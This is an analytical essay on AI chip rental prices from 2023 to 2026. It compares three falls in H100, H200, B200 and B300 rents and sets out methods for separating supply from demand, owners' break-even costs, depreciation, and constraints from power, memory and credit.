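The H200's percentage gain in that one week was nearly as large as its entire fall on Ornn's index since 11 November. A chip whose price can move 15 percent in a week will often appear to be crashing or recovering when little has changed. The B300's decline is more convincing because it lasted more than a month and appears in both sets of figures.

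On 2 December, the B200's rental price was $8.92 on the highest of its four available indexes. That was 2 percent below Ornn's late November reading and 6 percent below the implied price on 28 November. The indexes were so far apart that these small differences do not show that prices had started falling again.

There is little sign that the H100's rental price dropped during the third fall. EconoTimes's index of completed neocloud rentals rose over the 30 days to 16 October, when it stood at $2.74, and the implied price was rising in late November. That index may not be Ornn's, so its $2.74 can't safely be compared with Ornn's $3.28 from 7 September.

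### The three falls side by side

The table lists the chips in each fall in the order in which their prices turned. Every 2026 figure comes from Ornn's data.

| Fall | Chip | Prices from | High | Low or late reading | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | H100 | Cheah | Over $8, 2023 | $1 to $2, August 2024 | 75% or more |
| First | B200 | TrendForce | $3.20, early 2025 | $2.80, autumn 2025 | 12.5% |
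| Second | H200 | Ornn | About $7, early May 2026 | About $4, late May | 43% |
| Second | H100 | Ornn | $2.94, 25 May | About $2.50, August | About 15% |
| Second | B200 | Ornn | $6.11, 30 May | Lower by 22 June | Uncertain |
| Third | B300 | Ornn | About $14.30, mid-October | $10.87, 23 November | 24% |
| Third | B200 | Ornn | About $9.95, 8 November | $9.07, 23 November | 8.8% |
| Third | H200 | Ornn | About $7.80, 11 November | $6.53, 23 November | 16% |

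The two falls in rental prices in 2026 began with different chip generations. In May, the price of the H200, a Hopper chip, fell first, while the price of the B200, a Blackwell chip, kept rising for about three weeks. In October, the price of the B300, the newest and most expensive Blackwell chip, started falling more than three weeks before those of the B200 and H200.

The order is less certain where the dates are close. SpaceX资讯's chart of the autumn prices shows seven-day averages, which can make a peak appear several days late. If the November dates come from those averages, the three-day gap between the B200 and the H200 is too small to show which turned first. The H100 and B200 were only five days apart in May, and the H100's date may belong to a slightly different product. Errors of that size would not erase the long leads of the H200 in May and the B300 in October, although the H200's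 lead depends on the doubtful $7 reading.

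## How to tell a fall in demand from a rise in supply

The price alone can't show whether demand fell or supply rose. In the invented market, losing demand and adding chips lowered the price by the same amount. Telling the two apart requires a second fact, such as how many hours customers rented, what other chips or longer contracts cost, or exactly when the price began to fall.

### Price and hours rented

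New supply lowers the price and raises the number of hours customers rent. Weaker demand lowers both. To see the difference, suppose that owners find other uses for some of their chips when rents are low:

chips wanted = 16,000 − 2,000 × price in dollars

chips offered = 7,000 + 1,000 × price in dollars

At a rental price of $3, owners offer 10,000 chips and customers want to rent all of them. If owners then offer 1,500 more chips at every price, the price falls to $2.50 and customers rent 11,000. If customers instead want 1,500 fewer chips at every price, the price also falls to $2.50, but they rent only 9,500.

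In practice, owners hold few chips back, so a fall in demand may lower the price and leave the hours rented almost unchanged. The stock of chips also keeps growing, which can raise the hours rented even while demand weakens. The test therefore works best when it compares the change in hours with the recent trend.

The share of chips in use is easier to find than the number of hours rented, but it can't replace that number because it can fall when demand drops or when supply grows. An owner who rents out 8,000 of 10,000 chips has 80 percent in use. That share would fall to about 72 percent if customers stopped renting 800 chips, or if the owner added 1,100 chips that nobody had rented yet.

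### How large a shift a 15 percent fall implies

The H100's rental price fell by about 15 percent between May and August 2026. The size of the shift behind such a fall depends on the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage change in the quantity that customers want when the price changes by 1 percent. A common formula keeps the elasticity the same at every price:

hours wanted = K × price^(−elasticity)

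K is the overall level of demand. If the price falls to 0.85 of its old level and K stays the same, customers want 0.85^(−elasticity) times as many rental hours, so supply must have grown by that factor. If supply stays the same instead, K must have fallen to 0.85^(elasticity) of its old level.

| Elasticity of demand | Extra supply that would lower the price 15% | Loss of demand that would do the same |
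|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8% | 8% |
| 1 | 18% | 15% |
| 2 | 38% | 28% |

These percentages apply only to the part of the market where prices can move freely. If hourly rentals make up a tenth of all chips, an 18 percent increase in their supply equals less than 2 percent of all chips.

There seems to be no published estimate of the elasticity for chip rental. *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026), a theoretical paper on cryptocurrency mining that also performs AI work, applies the same formula to demand for AI inference. It sets the elasticity at 2, but only as an illustration.

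Token sales show how hard it is to estimate the elasticity of demand. According to EconoTimes, paid token use rose 79 percent in November 2026 while the average price fell 39 percent. If the lower price caused all of that growth, the elasticity was about 1.2. But spending had grown 40 percent in October, so use was probably rising for other reasons too. If use would have risen 20 percent at unchanged prices, the elasticity was only about 0.8. A price cut raises total spending only if the elasticity is above 1, so even whether price cuts raise or lower spending depends on a guess about how much use would have grown without them. Customers may also have switched to cheaper models, which lowers the average price even if no model's price changes.

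### The quantity data

The best data on quantity for the cheap end of the market come from Vast.ai, which publishes both prices and the share of machines in use. *The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work* (Basu, 2026) uses these data to study a sudden rise in demand. On 15 May 2026, a developer publicly released software for mining Pearl, a cryptocurrency that miners earn by multiplying matrices on GPUs. Rents for budget GPUs, mostly gaming cards, rose 38 percent, and the share in use rose from 57 to 94 percent. Price and quantity rose together, as expected when demand rises.

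The share of cards in use rose from 57 to 94 percent, so customers were renting 65 percent more cards, assuming the stock stayed the same. The price rose 38 percent, so each 1 percent rise in price went with about 1.7 percent more cards rented. Basu instead reports "near-unit elasticity", comparing the 38 percent rise in price with the 37-point rise in the share in use. The 1.7 figure is the elasticity of supply, because a rise in demand moves the market along the supply curve. It was high because many cards had been idle. With 94 percent in use, further demand would have raised the price and added few rentals.

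Comparable data for data-centre chips exist but are mostly private. Ornn records the share of chips in use each day alongside its prices. Friedman's *Three GPU Markets, Three Volatility Regimes* uses 90 days of these records, from October to December 2025, to study how much A100, H100 and H200 prices fluctuate, not why they fall. When at most 41.5 percent of H200s were in use, the chip's price volatility a week later averaged about 10.5 percent, compared with 36.8 percent when at least 64.6 percent were in use. A brief price dip in a busy H200 market is therefore weaker evidence of a change in demand than the same dip in a quiet one.

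The H100 had a weaker version of this pattern, and the A100 had the reverse. The results are also less certain than they appear from the statistics, because Friedman measured volatility over overlapping seven-day windows, and ninety days contain only about 13 separate weeks.

Quarterly company reports cover the long contracts. CoreWeave's contracted work reached $132.5 billion in the third quarter, up from the $104 billion reported in August (Sean, 2026, *CoreWeave's $132.5B backlog waits on 2.9 GW of power*), so customers were still signing large contracts shortly before rental prices fell in the autumn. But only about 1.7 of CoreWeave's 4.6 gigawatts of contracted power was running, so much of the backlog is for capacity that customers can't use yet. A backlog is also the product of price, hours and contract length, so a rise in any of the three can increase it.

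Nobody publishes the most important figures, which are how many hours customers rent each chip per week and how many chips are available to rent. Without them, unsold machines could reflect either a fall in demand or a rise in supply. The Information described "a sudden overhang of supply" in November 2026, but sellers would have faced the same overhang if deliveries had stayed on schedule and buyers had dropped out.

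### Comparing chip generations

A general loss of demand should lower the price of every chip, while a large increase in the supply of one chip should lower that chip's price most. The ratio between two chips' prices distinguishes these cases better than the gap in dollars. Suppose a B200 rents for $6 and an H100 for $3. If both prices fall 15 percent, to $5.10 and $2.55, the gap shrinks by 45 cents but the B200 still costs twice as much. If new B200s lower the prices to $4.80 and $2.70, the ratio drops to 1.78. If customers leave the H100 for the B200, the prices might go to $6.60 and $2.55, a ratio of 2.59.

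Rental prices for different chips moved together for long periods. In theCUBE's *Carmen Li, Silicon Data & Compute Exchange*, Li says that prices fell for all chips in 2025, and that the A100, H100 and B200 then each rose 15 to 20 percent at neoclouds in the early months of 2026. These shared movements make a problem with one chip an unlikely cause, but they don't show whether demand or supply was responsible. If a B200 does the work of two H100s and customers can switch freely, they will choose the B200 whenever it rents for less than twice the price of an H100. New B200s would then lower H100 rents by the same proportion as B200 rents, and the price ratio would stay at 2.

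In practice, customers can't switch freely between chips, and the ratio moves a lot. Tunguz (2026), in *GPU Spot Prices Surge 114% in Six Weeks*, attributes the narrow gap between the B200 and H200 in November 2025 to a flood of supply, and treats its later widening as a sign that older chips were losing value. But the H200's price rose 35 percent, from $2.33 on 30 December, according to Friedman, to about $3.15 in late April. Customers were willing to pay more for both chips, and the B200's price rose faster.

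The last week of November 2026 is a useful test of the third fall because the B300's price was still falling while the prices of the older chips rose. Based on prices and weekly changes reported by EconoTimes, the B300's premium over the B200 shrank from about 27 percent to 14 percent in seven days. A general loss of demand can't easily explain that, but new deliveries of B300s could, as could a large tenant reselling them or customers deciding that a B200 was good enough.

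### What long contracts imply about future prices

Silicon Data publishes rates for renting a B200 for 12 months, $6.72 an hour, and for 24 months, $5.99. Together they imply a price for the second year. A customer on the 24-month contract pays $5.99 in both years, or $11.98 for one hour in each. If the first year is worth $6.72, the second is worth:

(2 × $5.99) − $6.72 = $5.26

Money paid later is worth less today, so discounting the second year at 10 percent lowers the figure slightly, to about $5.19. Both figures are more than a quarter below Silicon Data's B200 index, which stood at $7.21 when the company compared it with the forward curve on 1 December.

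Silicon Data describes its curve as the industry's "collective expectation" of future on-demand prices, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). But a term rate also includes any discount or premium for the commitment itself. If providers accept 8 percent less on a 24-month contract because a committed customer makes it easier for them to borrow, the rate without that discount would be $6.51, and the implied second-year price would be $6.30. The 8 percent discount changes the forecast by more than a dollar because the calculation subtracts both years' discount from the second year's price. An 11 percent discount would account for the entire difference between the two contracts, with no expected fall in price.

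In a shortage, the curve could instead overstate the prices people expect. SiliconANGLE reports that long contracts sometimes cost more than on-demand rental because some companies are desperate to secure capacity.

The largest contracts suggest that the discount for commitment can be substantial. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) puts annual payments per megawatt at about $40 million for CoreWeave's contracts of three to six months, over $20 million for recent three-year contracts at IREN, another provider, and $9.7 to $18.7 million for the five-year contracts it examined. These figures can't isolate the discount, because the customers and providers differ and a five-year price also reflects expected falls in rent. A cleaner measure would compare two contracts signed on the same day for the same chip, only one of which lets the customer cancel.

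The curve has forecast prices poorly so far. In November 2025, it implied that a B200 would cost $3.91 an hour a year later. The actual price was $7.21, 84 percent higher. A discount for commitment would have had to be 46 percent to explain the whole error, so the market probably did expect lower prices and was wrong. The Kalshi traders who doubted the B200's recovery in June made a similar mistake. One wrong forecast doesn't prove that the curve is always too low, but a downward slope is not good evidence that rents are about to fall.

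Changes in term rates are more useful than their level. If the spot price is otherwise steady, a 15 percent dip that lasts two months lowers the average price over a year by only 2.5 percent, while a dip that lasts all year lowers it by 15 percent. If providers and customers expect a quick recovery, the 12-month rate should therefore barely change.

The same reasoning applies to the rise in 2026. TMTPost's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*, citing Silicon Data, reports that between May and November the B200's spot price rose 28 percent, its 12-month rate 22 percent and its 24-month rate 14 percent. If the rates above are the result of those increases, the May rates were about $5.51 for 12 months and $5.25 for 24, and the implied second-year price was about $5.00. That second-year price has since risen only 5 percent, to $5.26. Either market participants expected most of the rise to be temporary,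 or the discount for long commitments grew.

These figures compare whole months, so they don't show how term rates moved after the spot price peaked on 8 November. Term rates alone also can't distinguish a rise in supply from a fall in demand, because a lasting surplus of chips and a lasting loss of customers would both lower them.

### Testing dated events

An event study measures how far a price strays from its usual path after an event. The analyst chooses the date and the length of the window in advance, then estimates the normal weekly change from earlier weeks and subtracts it from the change in the window. If a B200's price usually rises 1 percent a week but falls 4 percent in the week after an event, the abnormal change is −5 percentage points. The analyst then compares this with the price's ordinary variation. If weekly changes often differ from the average by 6 points, a difference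 of 5 points could easily be chance.

Tunguz ran an informal version of this test on model releases. He found that every major release since September 2025 came before or during a jump in the B200's price. But he set no time window and used no comparison group, and a volatile price jumps so often that many releases could match by chance. Suppose ten jumps occur at random in 35 weeks, and a release counts as a match if a jump comes in the same week or the two after it. About 65 percent of randomly chosen dates would match. Tunguz says that the correlation is imperfect and that supply shocks matter too.

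Anticipation can hide an effect. Suppose a new rule lowers the rental price by 10 percentage points, but customers expect it, so the price falls 2 points in each of the four weeks before the rule starts and 2 more in its first week. An analyst who treats the weekly change in those four weeks as normal will calculate an abnormal change of zero for the first week of the rule. Anticipation can also create an effect. If customers hurry to rent before the rule starts, the price will rise and then fall back, even if the rule changes nothing in the long run.

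The B200's rental price fell in the autumn of 2026, when several possible causes came so close together that one price series can't separate their effects. A US rule that adds licence requirements for large clusters of advanced chips serving Chinese companies took effect on 19 November, 11 days after the price had peaked, so either the rule didn't start the fall or customers reacted early. SpaceX also cut its Blackwell prices that month, and token prices dropped.

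A difference-in-differences study tries to isolate an event's effect by comparing a group the event affected with one it didn't. The analyst measures the change in each group and subtracts the comparison group's change from the affected group's. Basu used this method to estimate how much Pearl mining had raised GPU rents. Rents rose 38 percent for budget cards, which miners used heavily, and about 15 percent for H100s and H200s, which miners used less. Basu's estimate of the effect of mining is the difference, 23 percentage points.

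The estimate assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend without the mining. Basu points out that budget prices had been flat for six months, but that covers only one group. Prices for one-year H100 contracts had been rising since October, which suggests that data-centre chips were already following a different trend. Around the day of the software release, the H200's price on Ornn's index was also falling sharply from its $7 spike, so the 15 percent figure could change a lot depending on the dates chosen.

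The same is true of the budget cards. Pearl had launched in March, and the share of RTX 3090 cards in use rose gradually from 57 to 77 percent before the May release. Basu reports that the card's price rose 31 percent in one comparison and 90 percent in another, which covers the two weeks after the release. Subtracting the same 15 percent leaves an effect of 16 to 75 percentage points.

The comparison group must also be unaffected by the change being studied. Suppose a restriction lowers B200 rents by 6 percent, and the customers it shuts out rent H100s instead, raising H100 rents by 4 percent. Comparing the two would give a 10-point effect on the B200, when the true figure is 6. AI chips are close enough substitutes that almost any comparison between them will have some error of this kind.

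### Sign-restricted models

Economists who study oil and other commodities face the same problem, and many of them use a statistical model called a sign-restricted vector autoregression. The model predicts each month's price and quantity from earlier months. Whatever it fails to predict must come from new shocks to supply or demand, but many combinations of shocks would fit the data equally well. Economists keep only the combinations that fit basic theory, in which a supply shock moves price and quantity in opposite directions and a demand shock moves them in the same direction. This leaves a range of possible explanations.

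That range can be wide. Suppose rents unexpectedly fall 15 percent in a month while hours rented rise 2 percent. The simple price-and-hours test would attribute the fall in rents to a rise in supply. But if the elasticity of demand is 1, the lower price alone should have raised hours by about 15 percent, so demand must have fallen by about 13 percent. If the elasticity of supply is 0.1, the lower price should have reduced the hours offered by 1.5 percent, so supply must have grown by about 3.5 percent. Weaker demand would then account for 79 percent of the fall in price.

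With a demand elasticity of 0.2, the lower price should have raised hours by only 3 percent. In that case, demand fell by 1 percent, which accounts for 22 percent of the fall in price. Both splits satisfy the sign restrictions. Economists narrow the range by ruling out implausible elasticities, which is hard in a market where nobody has measured them.

Models of the oil market often include inventories as well, because traders who expect higher prices store oil. People can't store unused GPU-hours, but they can hoard the chips. *AI Token Futures Market* reports that the purchase price of an H100 rose from about $25,000 to more than $40,000 during the 2023 shortage, which encouraged speculative hoarding. A model of AI computing would therefore need to track idle and undelivered chips.

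No one appears to have published a sign-restricted model of AI chip rents. The daily price indexes are only a few years old at most, and there is no matching public record of hours rented, so the restrictions can't be applied.

### Three explanations for one fall in B200 prices

GPU Markets' *Decomposing the B200 curve* (2026) tries to identify the cause of a particular fall. GPU Markets publishes a daily price based on neocloud listings. Between mid-March and mid-April 2026, its B200 price fell from $6.66 to $5.88, or about 12 percent. The note offers three explanations:

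- Supply grew faster than expected, and the B200 was starting the same decline that the H100 had gone through. Listed and contract rates should both settle at a lower level.
- Demand weakened. Listed and contract rates should fall together.
- Customers moved into long contracts, which the note calls absorption. Listed rates should fall while contract rates rise.

All three explanations fit a drop from $6.66 to $5.88, so GPU Markets used ordinary regression to relate 120 days of prices to announced B200 deployments, a measure of supply, and CoreWeave's order book, a measure of demand. It attributed less than a tenth of the fall to supply. To rule out weaker demand, it cited the rise in one-year H100 rates in the SemiAnalysis survey, and it concluded that the cause was absorption.

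The regression can't support that conclusion. CoreWeave reports its orders once a quarter, so the demand measure takes only two or three values in 120 days. High rents also encourage companies to order and install more chips, so orders and installations may be effects of price changes rather than causes. The note also cites slower growth in CoreWeave's orders as supporting evidence, but a move into long contracts should have made those orders grow faster.

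The contract evidence is better but involves a different chip. Listed B200 prices could have fallen because of new deliveries while H100 contract rates rose because customers were renewing. Rates for one-year B200 contracts would have been a fairer test.

The fall may not have been real. On Ornn's index, the B200's price more than doubled between early March and late April. In early March, sellers on GPU Markets were probably asking well over twice what Ornn's renters were paying, but by late April the two prices were much closer. Sellers may have lowered unrealistic asking prices while the prices renters paid rose.

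GPU Markets set out in advance what would prove it wrong, which few accounts of GPU prices do. If absorption continued, listed prices should have kept falling while contract rates rose. The direct test would use its own later listings. Silicon Data's figures offer an indirect one, and they show the B200's spot and contract rates rising together from May to November. If customers were leaving the spot market in April, that didn't hold prices down for long.

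### What each explanation predicts

The table gives the signs to look for when the spot price of at least one chip falls. Changes in hours are relative to trend. Slower progress at the frontier and limits on the labs have almost the same signs, so dates are the main way to tell them apart. New deliveries and resold capacity both raise the hours rented on the spot market, so distinguishing them requires knowing who is selling.

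| Explanation | Hours rented on the spot market | Price of newer chips relative to older ones | 12- and 24-month rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| More and newer chips | Up | Down at first, as the newest chips arrive | Down, possibly before the spot price |
| Slower progress at the frontier | Down | Down, if labs cut back on the newest chips | Down, especially for 24 months |
| Limits on training or releasing models | Down | Down, if labs cut back on the newest chips | Down less than spot, if the limits look temporary |
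| Limits on foreign customers | Down | Down, if the limits cover only newer chips | Down, if the limits look permanent |
| Demand moving from newer to older chips | Little change in total | Down, with older chips' rents rising | Down for newer chips, up for older ones |
| Demand moving from older to newer chips | Little change in total | Up, with older chips' rents falling | Up for newer chips, down for older ones |
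| Cheaper tokens from more efficient models | Down, if token use grows less than efficiency | Little change | Down |
| Large tenants reselling capacity | Up | Down if they resell newer chips, up if older | Down less than spot, if the surplus looks brief |
| Demand moving into long contracts | Down | Little change | Up |

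## More chips, newer chips and the cost of owning them

New chips lower rents by adding to the capacity that owners have to fill and by making older chips a worse deal. Both effects were present during the first fall in rents, from 2023 to 2025. In 2026 rents rose even though the supply of computing power kept growing fast.

### Two effects of new supply

A larger supply of chips lowers the price that the marginal renter pays. If the elasticity of demand is 1 and the demand curve stays the same, doubling the supply halves the price.

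The second effect puts a ceiling on what renters will pay for an older chip. Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* rates a B200 at about 2.5 times the computing power of an H100. A customer who can use either chip should therefore pay no more for an H100 than:

highest H100 price = B200 price ÷ 2.5

A B200 cost about $2.80 an hour to rent in the autumn of 2025, which gives a ceiling of $1.12 for the H100. One-year H100 contracts cost $1.70 an hour at the time, so prices can exceed the ceiling in practice. This is because some jobs are too small to fill a B200, some customers would have to adapt their software, and some can't find a B200 to rent.

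### What an owner needs to charge

The owner of a chip breaks even when the rent covers the chip's loss of value, the interest on the money tied up in it, hosting (space, cooling and staff) and power. An idle chip earns nothing, so the hours that customers do rent have to pay for all the others:

break-even price = (loss of value + interest + hosting + power) ÷ share of hours rented

Each cost in the brackets is in dollars per hour.

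Most of the figures needed to estimate the cost of owning a B200 are published. TrendForce, citing the Financial Times, gives a price of about $500,000 in late 2024. That must be for a server with eight B200s, because Epoch AI puts the chip alone at $37,000. Each chip with its share of the server then costs about $62,500. The Defiant reports that B3IQ, which sells AI hardware to individuals, charges 8 percent interest after a 30 percent deposit. Hydra Host's *For AI Platforms*, a calculator for prospective owners, assumes that customers rent each chip 93 percent of the time, though Hydra Host is a vendor and has reason to pick a high figure.

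| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase price, with server | $62,500 | TrendForce, late 2024 |
| Useful life | 5 years, no resale value | Cheah's lifespan for the H100, 2024 |
| Interest | 8% of the average value | The Defiant |
| Power draw | 2.1 kW | 50 megawatts for about 24,000 Blackwell chips |
| Electricity | $0.08 per kWh | Illustrative |
| Hosting | $150 per kW per month | Illustrative |
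| Share of hours rented | 93% | Hydra Host |

The hourly costs are then:

- Loss of value: $62,500 ÷ 43,800 hours = $1.43
- Interest: 8% × $31,250 ÷ 8,760 hours = $0.29
- Hosting: 2.1 × $150 ÷ 730 hours = $0.43
- Power: 2.1 × $0.08 = $0.17

These costs add up to $2.32 an hour, and dividing by 0.93 gives a break-even price of $2.49 an hour. The largest known AI data centre, which Amazon built for Anthropic, offers a rough check on the purchase price. Epoch AI estimates that it cost $35 billion for 1.1 gigawatts of capacity, or about $67,000 for every 2.1 kW, including the building.

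Some inputs matter much more than others. The next table changes one at a time and rounds the result to the nearest five cents.

| Change | Break-even price |
|---|---|
| None | $2.50 |
| Useful life of 3 years | $3.50 |
| Customers rent the chip 70% of the time | $3.30 |
| Server costs 25% more | $2.95 |
| Interest rate of 12% | $2.65 |
| Electricity price doubles | $2.65 |

The $2.49 is an average over five years, so if rents drop as the chip ages, the early years have to bring in more. For the H100, Cheah assumes that the rent falls to half its starting level over five years. On that assumption, the rent for a B200 has to start at about $3.32. If rents fall 40 percent every year, roughly as Cheah saw with the H100, it has to start at about $5.40. An owner who expected rents to fall that fast would not have bought a B200 to rent out at $2.80.

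For someone who already owns the chip, the loss of value, the interest and usually the hosting cost $2.15 an hour whether or not anyone rents it. If a customer offers $1.50, an owner who accepts pays another 17 cents for power and loses 82 cents an hour overall, compared with $2.15 for leaving the chip idle. Renting it out is better than leaving it idle at any price above 17 cents, or above 60 cents if the owner could also stop paying for hosting. Rents can therefore fall far below full cost without owners taking chips off the market.

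A widely repeated estimate of the A100's break-even price is probably too high. TrendForce cites the Financial Times' figure of about $4 an hour over five years, based on a purchase price of $199,000 in 2020. Epoch AI puts the price of one A100 at about $12,000, so the $199,000 looks like the price of an eight-chip server. One-eighth of that, spread over five years, is 57 cents an hour. With interest, hosting and power, the break-even price was probably closer to $1 than to $4, so the average rent of $1.65 in autumn 2025 would still have been profitable.

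### The H100's fall, 2023 to 2025

Epoch AI estimates that NVIDIA sold about 57,000 H100s in the first quarter of 2023 and 422,000 in the last. By the end of the year, total sales had reached about 928,000, nearly ten times the total at the end of March. Over roughly the same months, the ordinary rental price fell 39 percent, from $4.70 to $2.85.

That is a surprisingly small drop. With unchanged demand and an elasticity of 1, ten times as many chips would have pushed the price below 50 cents. At that elasticity, demand must have grown about sixfold, compared with 3.6 times at an elasticity of 2 and 7.6 times at 0.5. The calculation assumes that owners installed the chips promptly and offered the same share of them for rent throughout, neither of which is certain. Still, it would have been badly wrong to read the falling price as a sign of weak demand in 2023.

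The price kept falling in 2024 as delayed orders arrived. Cheah describes buyers who no longer needed their H100s by the time they came. These owners had already spent the money, so they undercut the main providers rather than risk leaving the machines idle. Tenants also resold reserved hours they couldn't use. Cheah expected the buyer of a new H100 to lose money if it rented for less than $1.65 an hour, and by August some were renting for less than that.

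Blackwell chips can't have caused this part of the fall, because NVIDIA didn't sell the first B200s until the fourth quarter of 2024. News that they were coming may have lowered the price of three-year reservations, but it was irrelevant to someone renting an H100 for a week in August.

Blackwell's effect came later. In the third quarter of 2025, NVIDIA sold only about 127,000 H100s and H200s, down from a peak of 791,000 a year earlier. By then it had sold about 2.3 million Blackwell chips, which Epoch AI's ratings make equal to 5.7 million H100s. That was more computing power than all the H100s and H200s it had ever sold. H100 rents went on falling until October, even though few new ones were arriving. (The total number of H100s and H200s had still risen by almost half in a year, so the first effect hadn't disappeared.)

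The chips' purchase prices suggest how much of the fall in rents Blackwell could explain. An H100 cost about $25,000. A B200 cost $37,000 but had about 2.5 times the computing power, so an H100's worth of computing power cost about $14,600, or 41 percent less. If H100 rents had fallen from $2.85 in the same proportion, they would have reached about $1.67, close to the $1.70 of one-year contracts in October 2025. The match is partly luck, since the two rents come from different sources and may cover different terms. But it shows that an ordinary improvement in hardware is large enough to explain a fall of this size.

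The improvement was ordinary by historical standards. Epoch AI studied 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and found that computing power per dollar doubled about every 2.5 years. At that pace, the cost of a fixed amount of computing falls about 25 percent a year. When rents fell 40 percent a year, a shortage premium was therefore shrinking too.

### Why rents rose in 2026

Rents for the A100, H100 and B200 each rose 15 to 20 percent in the early months of 2026, when the supply explanation implied another fall. The world's stock of AI computing power had tripled during 2025, according to Epoch AI. With unchanged demand and an elasticity of 1, that increase should have cut rents by two thirds.

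Supply hadn't slowed enough to explain this. Juniewicz and You (2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, find that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. Epoch AI estimates that it grew by a factor of about six in 2023. Supply was still growing very fast after the slowdown, so demand must have grown faster.

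Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) tries to measure growth in both the capacity to produce tokens and the number processed. It calculates how many tokens the world's Blackwell chips could produce running Kimi K2.6, a large open model, and corrects the result using 111 real performance tests. Capacity for a model of fixed size was growing about 3.4-fold a year, while the number of tokens processed, both at Google and across the industry, was growing about tenfold.

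Epoch AI acknowledges a weakness in the comparison, which is that nobody outside the companies knows which models produced those tokens. Many came from small, cheap models. If requests were short, the Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 could have handled all the world's tokens with a large model.

The shortage is easier to explain if requests are long. The chips could produce about 20 billion output tokens a second with 8,000 tokens of input, but only about 500 million with 128,000, a realistic input for a program that works through a large body of code. Customers who switch from short questions to long coding jobs can therefore use up to 40 times as much computing power for each token they receive.

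Spending by the largest labs also outpaced the supply of new chips. Anthropic's spending on computing was growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold (You, 2026, *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*). Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Part of the recent growth reflects higher rents, so the number of chips Anthropic used grew more slowly than its spending.

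Even the rise in A100 rents fits the explanation that newer chips put a ceiling on the rents of older ones. By Epoch AI's ratings, a B200 does the work of about eight A100s, so the ceiling on an A100's rent was about 35 cents an hour when a B200 rented for $2.80, and rose to about $1.13 when a B200 rented for $9.07 in late November 2026. A new chip also holds down older chips' rents only if customers can get it. In spring 2026 new Blackwell capacity was booked up for months, and customers who couldn't get a B200 rented whatever else was available.

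### How fast chips lose value

Rental companies have to decide how quickly to write off their chips. CoreWeave writes them off evenly over six years, a sixth of the original value each year. Critics think six years is too long because newer chips make old ones uncompetitive well before they break.

H100 rents support either side, depending on the date. The table compares each rent with the $4.70 that an H100 rented for when it arrived in March 2023.

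| Date | Price and type | Share of $4.70 | Value left on a six-year straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2024 | $2.85, typical rate | 61% | 86% |
| October 2025 | $1.70, one-year contract | 36% | 57% |
| March 2026 | $2.35, one-year contract | 50% | 50% |
| September 2026 | $3.28, short-term rental | 70% | 42% |

The prices come from three sources and cover different kinds of rental, so only large differences between them are informative. The critics seemed to be right in October 2025, but a year later the H100 rented for far more than the schedule implied.

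Comparing rents with the depreciation schedule, however, makes the owner's position look better than it is. A chip's value depends on all the rent it will still earn, so it can fall faster than the rent does. Suppose a chip's income after running costs falls by $1,000 a year, from $6,000 in its first year to $1,000 in its sixth. After three years, a six-year straight-line schedule still values the chip at half its original value, but the last three years bring in only $6,000 of the $21,000 total, or 29 percent. A straight-line schedule is roughly accurate only if rents stay level until the chip is retired.

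The best evidence that AI chips have a long working life is that customers keep renting old ones. The A100 came out in 2020, and its rental prices were rising in 2026. That same year, some customers renewed H100 contracts at the rates they had signed two or three years earlier. This makes a working life of six years believable, but it is much weaker evidence of what a chip will earn in its last few years, because a shortage caused both the rising prices and the renewals at old rates.

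Shortages also affect how long an old chip stays useful. Based on Epoch AI's figures, an A100 uses about 2.7 times as much electricity as a B200 for the same computing power. A data centre owner who has run out of power can therefore gain a lot by replacing A100s with B200s, while one who has spare power but can't get B200s will keep the A100s. SemiAnalysis (2026) identifies data centre capacity as the main limit on growth in 2025 and chip production as the main limit in early 2026. This fits the weak rents for old chips in 2025 and the strong rents in early 2026.

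The choice of depreciation schedule has no direct effect on rents. Annual depreciation on a $62,500 B200 is about $10,400 over six years or $15,600 over four, but customers pay the same rent either way. The schedule matters to investors and lenders, who decide how many more chips the owner can buy.

### Power, memory and factories

Several physical limits slow the arrival of new chips. TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, announced in January 2026 that it would spend up to $56 billion that year to expand. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that customers still wanted more. The blogger Alderson expects large numbers of new chip factories to open only in 2028.

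Memory is a second limit. According to Alderson, the price of DDR5, a common type of server and computer memory, rose from $110 to $415 between May and December 2025. AI chips also need stacks of faster memory, called high-bandwidth memory. *Racing to Sustain Jevons' Paradox* (Tunguz, 2026) cites a 20 percent rise in contract prices for the current type of high-bandwidth memory and a forecast that the price of the next type will double in 2027. If expensive memory added 25 percent to the price of a B200 server, the break-even price would rise by about 46 cents.

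Chips also need a data centre to run in, and Alderson expects many data centres to open late because of shortages of power, memory and construction workers. In the third quarter of 2026, less than half of CoreWeave's contracted power was active. Epoch AI's capacity figures count chips sold, so they include some that don't yet have a data centre to run in. When a delayed site opens, many chips can reach the market at once, so rental prices may fall even in a month when NVIDIA's shipments were normal.

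A shortage at the largest companies doesn't always raise spot prices. In late July, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said the company wouldn't have enough capacity to meet demand in 2026 and expected the same in 2027. Tunguz noted a few days later that the B200's spot price had held flat.

### Credit

Most neoclouds borrow to buy chips, so lenders can limit supply too. By mid-2026, SemiAnalysis considered financing one of the biggest obstacles to further growth.

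Lenders had reason to hesitate even when rents were near record highs, because a loan lasts for years and the spot price can change in weeks. Suppose an owner borrows 70 percent of the $62,500 price of a B200 for three years at 8 percent. The payments come to about $1,370 a month. Allowing for hosting, power and some idle hours, the owner needs a rent of about $2.67 an hour to keep up. The rent on 30 May was $6.11, well above that. But if rents then fell 40 percent a year, they would be $3.67 in the second year and $2.20 in the third, and the owner would run short before repaying the loan.

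A long contract with a reliable customer removes most of this risk, and some customers prepay so much that the owner hardly needs to borrow. SemiAnalysis describes neoclouds that can ask for a prepayment large enough to fund an entire cluster. This is plausible, since a B200 rented at Silicon Data's 24-month rate of $5.99 an hour brings in about $105,000 over the contract, and a 60 percent prepayment would cover the cost of the server.

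Hourly customers don't prepay, so a lack of credit should hurt suppliers of on-demand chips most. It could also raise spot prices more than contract prices.

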